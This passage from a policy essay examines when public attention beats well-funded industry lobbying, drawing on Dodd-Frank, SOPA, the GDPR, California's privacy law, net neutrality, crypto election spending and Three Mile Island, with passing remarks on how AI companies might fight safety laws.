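Research on public opinion tests the theory more directly, and most of it supports the idea that voters have more influence when an issue is salient. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, Burstein (2003) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that opinion had a substantial effect on policy, that the effect was greater on salient issues, and that it remained strong after allowing for interest groups. He later argued that such studies make governments look more responsive than they are, because researchers tend to pick issues the public already cares about.

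*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) reduced this problem by covering 39 policies in every American state. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on salient issues. Salience was among the strongest influences on the match, along with term limits and how professional a state's legislature was. The finding is still a correlation. Politicians may publicise an issue when they already plan to do something popular about it, which would produce the same pattern.

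*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that ordinary voters have little influence. It compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of middle-income Americans, the views of affluent Americans and the positions of major interest groups. With all three taken into account, middle-income Americans had almost no separate influence. In reply, *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reported that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time.

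The reply makes the United States look less like an oligarchy, but it doesn't show that middle-income voters have much power. They may often get what they want only because richer people want it too. Neither result provides much evidence about salience, because the main comparisons don't separate the issues people cared about from the rest. Pollsters had asked the public about all 1,779 proposals, so the sample also leaves out the obscure subjects where quiet politics should be strongest.

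The passage of the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation after the 2008 crash, shows how public attention might change a politician's calculation. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of a book by Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee, describes how Senate Republicans were blocking the bill in April 2010 to get concessions. Then Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which employees had disparaged investments the bank was selling to its clients. The opposition collapsed almost overnight, and the bill became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee argue that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but blocking it had become more politically damaging.

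In the model's terms, s rose while d stayed the same. But one case can't show that the hearing was decisive, because senators had also been negotiating over the bill and voters had been angry at banks for well over a year.

An experiment provides better evidence that a scandal can raise an issue's salience. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read an article about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that got access to the private data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Others read a neutral article about a retailer. Everyone then rated how important regulating technology companies was to them.

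Reading about the scandal raised that rating by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.55 in the United States. It also increased support for regulation in all four countries, with no significant difference between left and right. People said they were more likely to take political action, such as contacting a representative, but this effect was significant only in Germany and the United States.

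But these were importance ratings, and Culpepper and colleagues measured only what people intended to do. The results show that a scandal can make people care more, but not that it would raise s enough for a politician to drop a donor.

Scandals don't always have this effect on politics. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's own scientists had modelled global warming since the late 1970s, yet the company spent decades casting doubt on climate science. American climate policy barely changed. Culpepper and Lee say this is because most Americans had already made up their minds about the climate, whereas few had firm views on financial regulation in 2010. If so, attention helps the public most while an issue is still unfamiliar and the parties haven't taken sides. Prospect doubts that scandals still have this effect even on such issues, because the book's best examples are at least ten years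 old and people now get their news from more divided sources.

### When companies win in public

Some companies have spent money to draw more public attention to an issue. When the European Union planned to make banks hold more capital as a cushion against losses, German banks campaigned publicly against the rules. They persuaded other businesses and trade unions that the rules would make it harder for small firms to borrow, and the EU loosened the requirements. Morgan and Ibsen cite this case as evidence that increasing public attention can help business.

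Swiss business groups won a similar fight over inheritance tax. They said a proposed increase would put small and medium-sized firms out of business, the press repeated the argument, and voters soundly rejected the increase.

In the model, these campaigns worked by changing d. If a company persuades most voters that a rule would hurt them, d becomes negative, and the company does better the more voters care. An AI company could try this by arguing that a safety rule would destroy small start-ups or jobs.

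In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, issues that involved richer lobbying coalitions tended to get more attention from the media and government, with a correlation of 0.25. Money may buy attention, or big issues may attract money. But buying publicity does not always work. Telephone companies paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone service and recruited dozens of citizens' groups to give it "a human face", but the campaign failed.

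Public warnings about the economy can also fail. British companies said leaving the European Union would do great damage, but supporters of leaving dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear". Unlike Swiss business in the tax case, British business was divided, with smaller firms split over membership. Culpepper thinks companies are most likely to win over the public when they are united. Attention therefore forces companies to win an argument in public, which is harder than persuading a committee, but they sometimes succeed.

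Companies can also keep lobbying after public attention fades. A legislature may pass a law at the height of public anger, but officials often spend years writing the detailed rules. Dodd-Frank left hundreds of these rules to government agencies. By then most voters have moved on, while the companies still employ the same lawyers and lobbyists. Culpepper and colleagues note that business interests can often weaken laws after they pass. A senator who backed a bill because voters were watching can still help a donor two years later by pressing an agency for an exemption, and very few of those voters will hear about it.

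## In which earlier technology disputes did public attention beat organised money?

Public attention helped defeat a well-funded industry in at least four technology disputes: American car safety in 1966, online piracy in 2012, European data protection in 2013 and 2014, and California's privacy law in 2018. Other factors also helped each time. In three of the disputes, someone had drafted a law before the decisive scandal broke, and in two, the winning side had plenty of its own money. Attention mainly made officials think that voters would notice if they sided with the industry.

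### Car safety, 1966

More than 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965, and most safety campaigns blamed careless drivers. *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (Weingroff, 2003) describes how car makers largely set their own safety rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 1959 and again in 1962 to set standards only for cars the government bought. The bill became law only in 1964, after its sponsor agreed to support a senator's bill on medical care for fishermen. According to the lawyer Ralph Nader, officials then let company engineers comment on the standards right up to printing. He thought the result mostly endorsed equipment the companies already sold.

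Nader had worked part-time for the Labor Department at $50 a day. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, argued that the cars themselves were dangerous, and its first chapter attacked General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. GM hired private detectives, who questioned his acquaintances about his personal life and, according to press reports, employed women to proposition him. GM at first called the investigation routine. On 22 March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised Senate hearing, and the publicity turned the book into a bestseller.

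Congress was already working on traffic safety when the scandal over the detectives broke. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings in March 1965, eight months before the book came out. President Johnson said in January 1966 that he would propose a law, and he sent Congress a bill on 2 March, at about the time the first articles about the detectives appeared. The book may have influenced his bill, but the scandal came too late to do so.

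The scandal seems to have made the final law tougher. Weingroff quotes Helen Kahn of *Automotive News*, a trade paper, who wrote that the industry first wanted no bill at all, then offered to accept one that let the companies and the states set standards through a joint commission. After the bad publicity about the detectives and car defects, it asked the House for mandatory standards, though it still wanted a large role for the commission. According to Kahn, the House strengthened its version to avoid looking as if it had "sold out", and negotiators for the two chambers then kept the strongest parts of each bill.

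A related provision allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In August 1965 the House wanted to withhold highway money from states that had no approved safety programme, but House and Senate negotiators removed the penalty. A year later Congress passed such a penalty. Democrats had their largest House majority since 1936 in both years, so party strength can't explain the change. The states had more to lose from the penalty than the car makers did, which suggests that road safety measures in general had become harder to oppose.

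President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. It required federal standards for new cars, made manufacturers tell buyers about safety defects, and set fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Henry Ford II called many of the first standards unreasonable and warned that his company would have to close if it couldn't meet them, according to The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety*.

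The law survived, but regulators soon stopped using it as Congress had intended. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes how the new safety agency at first forced carmakers to add features they had not planned, but had largely stopped by the mid-1980s. It lost important court cases, and drivers were furious at attempts to make them wear seat belts. The agency turned instead to recalling defective cars, which courts and Congress accepted more readily. When it returned to writing rules, mostly after 2000, it largely required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

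Its effect on deaths is also disputed. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 5.5 in 1966 to 3.34 in 1980. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, estimated that 3.5 million lives were saved between 1966 and 2014 (Common Dreams, 2016). That estimate is based on the falling death rate, so it appears to include lives saved by every cause of the fall, including better roads. Mashaw and Harfst report that the agency's own research suggests much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

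### The Stop Online Piracy Act, 2012

Film studios wanted a law against online piracy, and in early 2012 they seemed likely to get one. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let courts order search engines, payment companies and others to stop dealing with foreign websites accused of piracy. Chris Dodd, a former senator, chaired the studios' trade association. PIPA had 23 Democratic and 16 Republican co-sponsors, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. The Senate had scheduled a vote for 24 January.

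On 18 January Wikipedia and many other websites went offline in protest. Google blacked out its name on its home page and linked to information about the bills. MarTech's *SOPA Stats* (2012) reports 7 million petition signatures and 3.9 million tweets about SOPA. The news organisation ProPublica had been recording legislators' positions and published a comparison in *SOPA Opera Update*.

| Position on the bills | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
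|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Most of these legislators had not taken a public position before the blackout, although people often remember it as the day Congress changed its mind. The "oppose" and "leaning no" groups grew by a total of 111, while the number of supporters fell by only 15, so about seven in eight of the additions came from the unknown or undecided group. ProPublica had no "leaning no" category until that Wednesday, so a few of these legislators may have had doubts earlier. It also relied on readers to report what their representatives were saying, and supporters had little reason to speak up that day.

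A smaller group, at least six co-sponsors by ProPublica's count, withdrew their support on 18 January. ProPublica found nobody who came out in favour that day. The digital rights group EFF, which opposed the bills, cited seven withdrawals in the Senate alone.

The Senate dropped its bill even though more senators had declared support than opposition. By the evening of 19 January, according to ProPublica figures quoted by Thoeny (2012), 37 senators supported the legislation and 22 opposed it, while in the House 26 members supported it and 100 opposed it. Many senators were still uncommitted, however, and Senator Rand Paul had promised a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to overcome. The Longest Now's *SOPA* (2012) noted that Harry Reid, who led the Senate's Democrats, told them they were free to vote against the bill, and that Dodd called for a summit with the internet companies. Leaders postponed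 both bills indefinitely, and neither reached a floor vote.

SOPA is a poor example of ordinary people defeating money, because it was also a fight between two rich industries. Google said the bills would "censor the Web" and burden American businesses (Schwartz 2012, *SOPA Backers Lose Ground*), but it had its own commercial reasons to oppose rules on what search engines could link to.

The 2012 protest against SOPA and PIPA is better evidence that attention can matter when both sides have money. Technology companies already opposed the bills on 17 January, when known supporters in Congress outnumbered known opponents by more than two to one. Legislators' public positions changed a great deal over the next two days, though neither industry's wealth can have changed much. The technology companies, unlike the studios, could also put a political message in front of millions of people who had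 come to look something up. An AI company with a popular chatbot could do the same to defeat a safety law.

### Snowden and Europe's data protection law

The companies that had helped defeat SOPA opposed stricter privacy rules in Europe. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Its draft required companies to get explicit consent before collecting personal data and allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's global income.

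*How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes an intense campaign to weaken the regulation. The head of Facebook's lobbying team in Brussels had spent 15 years in the European Parliament, and Google's team included a former European Commission official. American diplomats warned that the law would slow trade. By May 2013 the committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments. Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was responsible for steering the law through Parliament, told *Le Monde* that over 80% of the amendments suggested by outsiders came from companies, mainly Silicon Valley giants. Germany, Britain and Sweden were resisting the proposal in the Council, where national governments meet.

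On 6 June 2013 the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, said she would not accept less protection than the 1995 directive gave. By then she was defending the old law's standards more than promoting her own. Within about a day, newspapers published the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described how the agency obtained data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies.

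Reding began calling the regulation Europe's answer to the scandal. Conservative members of Parliament who had been sympathetic to business asked for a clause against NSA surveillance, and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, criticised Britain for delay. That autumn the committee approved a strengthened text by 48 votes to 1, according to Rossi. The full Parliament approved it in March 2014 by 621 votes to about ten. After Parliament and the national governments reached agreement, the law took effect in May 2018. It left out some of what privacy campaigners wanted, according to Prospect.

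Snowden's disclosures rescued a strong draft of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Parliament seemed ready to weaken. The Commission's draft was more than a year old by then, and Europe's data protection supervisor had praised it as a "huge step forward". Rossi reports that committees advising on the draft had given opinions that matched what companies wanted. But the lead committee had postponed its own vote, so it is uncertain how much Parliament as a whole would have weakened the draft.

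Rossi's evidence on salience is also indirect. He counted articles about internet privacy or the regulation in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries, and found that the number tripled after the disclosures. The count measures media coverage and would have included many stories about spying that never mentioned the regulation, so it can't show how many Europeans were following the law.

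The head of the technology trade group DigitalEurope complained that Reding was confusing two subjects, because the scandal was about government surveillance and her law was about companies. He had a point, but the disclosures had also damaged trust in companies, and Albrecht argued that weak rules in Europe would help those who already operated under weak rules in America. Supporters of the GDPR could use public anger about government surveillance because they had a believable way to connect it to their law.

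The companies' nationality probably hurt them as well. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* that close public attention weakens foreign companies in particular. When the public is watching, EU institutions worry about their legitimacy and listen to a wider range of groups, and campaigners can draw attention to how much power foreign companies have. An earlier conference paper, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, argues that American multinationals' expertise, money and connections, which normally help them, become liabilities under such attention. It tested this on five key parts of the GDPR, using leaked position papers from business groups.

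That is a plausible account of one law, but the scandal that drew public attention to privacy also made American companies look bad, so it is hard to tell how much each effect mattered. A scandal about a European company would better test whether public attention is enough.

### Why did Snowden not produce a privacy law in Washington?

Snowden's disclosures about technology companies seem to have hurt privacy legislation in the United States. Confessore (2018), in *The Unlikely Activists Who Took On Silicon Valley*, describes a technology industry with unusual access to the Obama administration. By one estimate, people from Google visited the White House about once a week. The administration had nevertheless proposed a "consumer-privacy bill of rights" in February 2012, and officials were still working on a detailed bill when the Snowden stories appeared.

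Confessore reports that the proposal lost its momentum and its moral authority because of the scandal. The government was asking companies to respect people's privacy just as the public learned what government spies were collecting. Technology companies joined civil liberties groups in demanding limits on the NSA. When the administration released its privacy bill in 2015, after dozens of meetings with businesses and lobbyists, the text was full of exceptions. Consumer groups thought it did far too little, an industry group called it burdensome, and the White House did little to promote it. That June, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which restricted NSA surveillance and had the technology companies' support.

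Public attention in America did lead to a law, but one aimed at the government. The companies could present themselves in Washington as victims of their own government, while in Brussels they looked like accomplices of a foreign power. Interviewed with Taeku Lee for Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), Culpepper attributed the difference to timing and institutions. Europe had a bill before the European Parliament when people became angry, whereas the American bill was not finished until much later.

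The comparison is a problem for the simplest version of Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, in which business loses power as public attention rises. American technology companies got a great deal of attention in 2013 and still avoided a privacy law.

### California, 2018

California's privacy law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who could afford to pay for a campaign. He became interested in privacy after a Google engineer told him at dinner that people would "flip out" if they knew what information the company had about them. He found that the United States had no single law on personal data and decided to put a privacy law to California's voters. Under his proposal, consumers could find out what kinds of information a large business had collected about them and tell it to stop selling or sharing that information.

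Mactaggart faced an industry that was well established in the state. Facebook had 67 lobbyists in state capitals across the country when he started, up from 10 in 2012, according to Confessore's analysis. Google's parent company spent more on lobbying in 2017 than any other American corporation. Mactaggart finished the text of his proposal by November 2017, with help from Ashkan Soltani, a privacy researcher who had watched the Obama bill fail. Taking the proposal directly to voters let them avoid the legislature, where the companies were strongest.

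The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data broke in March 2018, and Congress questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, within weeks. In California, Mactaggart's initiative qualified for the November ballot, and legislators offered to pass a similar law if he withdrew it.

Legislators introduced the bill, AB 375, on 21 June, and the governor had to sign it by 28 June for the deal to work, according to Hunton's *California Assembly Bill Aims to Avert State Ballot Initiative Related to Privacy* (2018). Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same afternoon, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week* (2018). Mactaggart accepted a somewhat weaker law because it was certain, while a ballot campaign would have been an expensive fight with the technology companies.

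The industry disliked the law, but companies had a reason to let it pass, so the unanimous vote was not a complete defeat for their lobbyists. Sidley's *California Enacts Broad Privacy Laws Modeled on GDPR* (2018) says that industry strongly opposed both the bill and the initiative but went along with the compromise. Culpepper explains that legislators could amend a law they had passed themselves. Companies that expected to lose in November could therefore accept the bill in June and try to weaken it before it took effect in 2020.

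The law's text mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal, as AEI's *Cambridge Analytica a Redux* points out, and Culpepper thinks the scandal convinced legislators that voters would pass the initiative. But Mactaggart had started work on the initiative well before the scandal, and he had spent more than $3 million of his own money by the time the law passed. Without that money, there would probably have been no initiative for legislators to fear. The scandal alone didn't produce a comparable federal law, although members of Congress had the same news and the chance to question Zuckerberg in person. The most important difference may be that Congress faced no public vote on privacy that November.

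Technology companies began trying to weaken the California law as soon as it passed. Mactaggart responded with a second ballot initiative in 2020. Public attention had faded by then, but he could return to the ballot because he had the money. The initiative won about 56% of the vote and allowed legislators to strengthen the law but not to weaken it. Culpepper says the companies then turned to other states, and that Amazon wrote the privacy bill Virginia passed. About 20 states now have privacy laws, and he considers California's by far the strongest.

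### What did the winning sides have in common?

The winners had several practical advantages when the public began paying attention, but only California had all those listed in the table.

| Dispute | Text already drafted | Clear opponent | Deadline or public vote | Allies with resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety | Johnson's bill | General Motors | No fixed date | The president and senior senators |
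| SOPA | None needed, since the aim was to stop a bill | Film studios | Senate vote set for 24 January | Google, Wikipedia and other large websites |
| GDPR | The Commission's draft | American technology companies | Votes in Parliament, but no fixed deadline in June 2013 | Reding, Albrecht and data protection authorities |
| California | Mactaggart's initiative | Facebook and other data companies | 28 June, then the November ballot | Mactaggart, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media |

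Having a bill already drafted helps because companies can otherwise wait for people to lose interest. Reding could ask Parliament to vote for a text within months of the Snowden disclosures, whereas Obama's officials spent well over a year drafting theirs, and much of the pressure had gone by the time they finished. Opponents of a bill have an easier task because they can win without agreeing on an alternative. In their large study of Washington lobbying, Baumgartner and others found the same advantage for groups that defend existing policy.

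The opponent has to be easy to recognise and blame. GM became such an opponent when it investigated a critic, and Facebook did when it lost control of its users' data. The story may not also need sympathetic victims. In Lee and Culpepper's experiments, articles that focused on particular victims moved opinion about as much as articles that simply described what a company had done. Lee had expected victims to be necessary, as campaigners often assume.

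Deadlines helped in California and in the SOPA dispute by forcing legislators to take a position while the public was paying attention. They don't seem essential, since Congress passed the car safety law without one, about six months after Johnson proposed it. Johnson and the committee chairmen kept that bill moving.

Allies may be the hardest condition to do without. Everyone who won these disputes had either money or someone in power already on their side, as well as public attention. Nader had little money, but a Senate committee on his side could make GM's president answer questions on television. Mactaggart held no public office but could pay for signatures.

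Party loyalty was less of an obstacle than it is on many issues. By 19 January 2012, 55 Democrats and 67 Republicans in Congress opposed SOPA or PIPA, and the California vote was unanimous. Lee argues that corporate scandals can unite voters because most people don't associate a company with a party. A politician can then turn against the industry without breaking with her own party.

These four disputes are well known partly because attention won, so they can't show how often it beats money. Washington's failed privacy bill shows that a large scandal can leave an industry's position intact or even improve it. Lee told Grossmann that if researchers pooled every corporate scandal, the average effect on policy might be small and might not be positive. He and Culpepper study the exceptions to learn how reform becomes possible, rather than how likely it is.

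## Where did attention fade, or produce rules that remain disputed?

Public attention did not settle two long American disputes, over net neutrality and cryptocurrency. Campaigners for net neutrality won strong rules in 2015 and lost them two years later. The collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022 turned many people against crypto, yet the industry helped elect a friendly Congress in 2024. Fear of nuclear power and of genetically modified crops led to strict rules that have survived for decades, though people still argue about whether those rules were worthwhile.

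### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers such as Comcast and Verizon should treat all lawful websites alike, without blocking any or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can require this only if the law classes broadband as a "telecommunications service", because the agency has very little power over an "information service".

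Net neutrality is a technical subject, but in June 2014 the comedian John Oliver explained it on television and urged viewers to write to the FCC. The agency received nearly four million comments that year. In November President Obama called for a stricter classification of broadband, and in February 2015 the commissioners adopted it in a 3–2 party-line vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Broadband Networks* (2015). Obama had supported net neutrality since his first presidential campaign, so the comments probably strengthened the rules more than they changed his mind.

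Donald Trump's election gave Republicans a majority on the FCC, and on 14 December 2017 they voted to repeal the net neutrality rules. A week earlier, pollsters at the University of Maryland had given 1,077 registered voters a short briefing and the best arguments from each side. *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (Program for Public Consultation, 2017) reports that 83% then opposed repeal, including 75% of Republicans. The pollsters repeated the exercise three months after the vote, adding the FCC's own defence of its decision, and 86% opposed repeal, according to *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* (2018).

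These polls measured what people thought once they had read about the subject, but not how much they cared. In the model of a candidate choosing between a donor and voters, *d* was about 0.67, because 83% opposed repeal and 16% favoured it. The polls didn't measure *s*, the share who would switch their vote. The commissioners who made the decision weren't elected. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to reverse the repeal, but the House never voted on it, and health care dominated that autumn's election campaign.

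The FCC's comment system was no better as a measure of public feeling. It received more than 22 million comments in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Broadband companies had secretly funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, and a college student in California who supported net neutrality seems to have submitted another 7.7 million (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* gives both figures). That leaves about four million genuine comments, roughly as many as in 2014. The fake comments gave officials who wanted to ignore the genuine ones a good excuse to do so.

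The rules then changed with the presidency, until a court stopped the cycle.

| Date | Decision | Federal rules in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | The FCC adopts strong rules | Yes |
| December 2017 | The FCC votes to repeal them | No, from 2018 |
| April 2024 | The FCC votes to restore them | No, because a court postponed them |
| January 2025 | A federal appeals court strikes them down | No |

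The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains how the FCC could keep reversing itself. Under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. One appeals court upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal on this basis. In June 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, then ruled on 2 January 2025 that broadband is an information service.

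The ruling changed nothing for consumers that day because the 2024 rules had never taken effect, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted. But it made future rules much harder to adopt. Campaign groups decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). Unless the courts reverse their position, federal net neutrality rules now require an act of Congress.

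State laws have lasted longer. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules, and the FCC probably can't override them because it has so little authority over broadband. The Trump administration has tried to get around this by attaching conditions to federal money. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion to extend broadband to 270,000 people, on terms that forbid it to enforce its net neutrality law. The state announced that it would keep the law anyway (Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). That dispute has drawn far less attention than the one in 2017, perhaps partly because most people never noticed their internet getting worse after the repeal, although the state laws may have helped prevent that.

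### Crypto after FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. The following spring, a Pew survey found that about three quarters of Americans who had heard of cryptocurrency lacked confidence in its safety and reliability.

Crypto's opponents therefore had a scandal and a villain, as Nader had with General Motors, but they lacked a suitable bill. Bankman-Fried himself had lobbied for the best-known proposal in Congress at the time, and it lost support after his company failed. Most people had also never owned crypto, so they had little reason to vote on the issue even if they despised the industry.

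The crypto industry had more reason to act. The exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz became the main donors to Fairshake, a super PAC that backed pro-crypto candidates in both parties. Crypto super PACs spent $130 million on the 2024 elections, according to *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026). Their largest target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. They spent about $40 million to replace him with the Republican Bernie Moreno. They also spent more than $10 million to help the Democrat Elissa Slotkin win a Senate seat in Michigan. The ads rarely mentioned crypto. Those against Katie Porter in California, for example, were about her character.

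Brown, Porter and most of the industry's other targets lost. Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

### Did the money elect them?

Fairshake's success in 2024 is weak evidence that its spending won votes, because so many of the industry's favourites were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Forecasts had given 32 of them at least a 75% chance of winning, and 27 of those at least a 90% chance. If the forecasts were right, the group could expect at least 28 wins without changing any votes. Fairshake had its own list of candidates, so the figures don't apply to it directly, but White, a long-standing critic of the industry, says it also tended to back likely winners.

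The close races are harder to judge. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate despite the ads, and he might well have lost without them. Slotkin won by about 19,000 votes, a margin small enough that $10 million could have made the difference, but so could many other factors.

The money may have influenced politicians more than voters. Slotkin's opponent, the Republican Mike Rogers, had said in 2017 that he was "not a big fan of Bitcoin" and associated it with human trafficking. By 2024 he supported crypto, and he was baffled when Fairshake backed Slotkin. In 2026 he ran again with a crypto group's endorsement and described himself as a long-time supporter of the industry. He could have changed his mind for other reasons, but he did so as the industry was becoming one of the biggest spenders in American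 elections.

In 2025 Congress passed a law to encourage the use of stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to the dollar. The House also passed the Clarity Act, the industry's main goal. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains that the act would have split oversight of crypto between two regulators, with most of it going to the much smaller one, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Both bills would have had strong support without Fairshake's spending, because Republicans controlled Congress and Trump's family had crypto businesses, though Fairshake's critics and admirers both attribute the votes to that spending.

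### Crypto's losses in 2026

Fairshake's reputation suffered in the March 2026 Democratic primaries in Illinois. It spent about $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination. It also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported regulating crypto, and he won his House primary. Matt Brown (2026) notes in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the technology groups' ads only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to fight Trump.

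White reports in *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective* that crypto groups spent $14.2 million in the state, $12.8 million of it on losing causes. The rest went to outcomes that were already likely. One apparent success was the defeat of Robert Peters, another supporter of regulation, but he had been polling third and got 12% of the vote.

Fairshake lost in Illinois, though it's less clear that voters were punishing crypto. Stratton had the endorsement of Governor JB Pritzker, who gave at least $5 million to a super PAC supporting her. DL News, a crypto news site, reported that the contest became a referendum on outside influence as much as on policy. If so, the spending had become an issue even though crypto had not.

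The Clarity Act failed in the Senate on 15 September, when the motion to take it up got 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed (EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026)). Moderate Democrats had been drifting away from the industry since at least the summer, according to Davis-Diver (2026), in *Crypto Democrats Are Ghosting the Industry*. They had reason to, because by early 2026, 92% of what crypto companies and their executives gave directly to candidates and partisan committees was going to Republicans, and some of Fairshake's former donors had moved to openly pro-Trump groups. Crypto had split both parties internally, but it was starting to become a partisan issue.

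In November the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won decisively. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that Fairshake had still won 29 of its 34 races by the next day, with several not yet called, but only three of the six House races in which it spent $1 million or more. White lists seven competitive contests that had been decided and in which pro-crypto groups took part. The groups lost all but one of them, in Nebraska, where Fairshake spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn.

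Doubts about whether crypto money won the 2024 elections apply equally to these defeats. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and they would probably have lost even without crypto money. Still, the results weaken the threat Fairshake relied on. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes them as upending what had looked like a reliable way to turn money into power. The stablecoin law remains in force, but the Clarity Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first (Daodu (2026), in *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*).

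### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the building around the reactor held. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimated that the two million people in the area received an average radiation dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray.

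Polls compiled in Rosa and Dunlap's *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994) show that for most of the 1970s, more Americans favoured building new nuclear plants than opposed it. Support dropped quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and by the early 1980s a majority opposed new plants.

Regulation changed too, although Birkland found fewer concrete results than after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and detailed plans for evacuating people near a plant. The power companies feared that another accident anywhere would ruin them all, so they set up an institute to inspect each other's reactors.

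Annual reactor orders in the United States had already fallen by about 95% before the accident, which many people also credit or blame for ending the construction of nuclear plants there. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They eventually cancelled all 41 of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Much of that earlier decline had economic causes. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. Building costs were also rising. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), found that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt roughly tripled between American reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, counting only reactors finished before the Three Mile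 Island accident. Some of that increase came from safety and environmental rules that predated the accident, so public concern may have contributed to it even though the accident could not have.

The accident made it harder to open plants that were still under construction. On Long Island, the local utility had nearly finished its Shoreham plant when Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area, and refused to take part in the emergency plan that the new rules required. The plant cost nearly $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

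One reading is that this response was sensible because the public forced officials to take precautions they had neglected. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that the NRC had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. The industry also seems not to have been learning well enough by itself. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before the accident, and operators there made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a warning, but it never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

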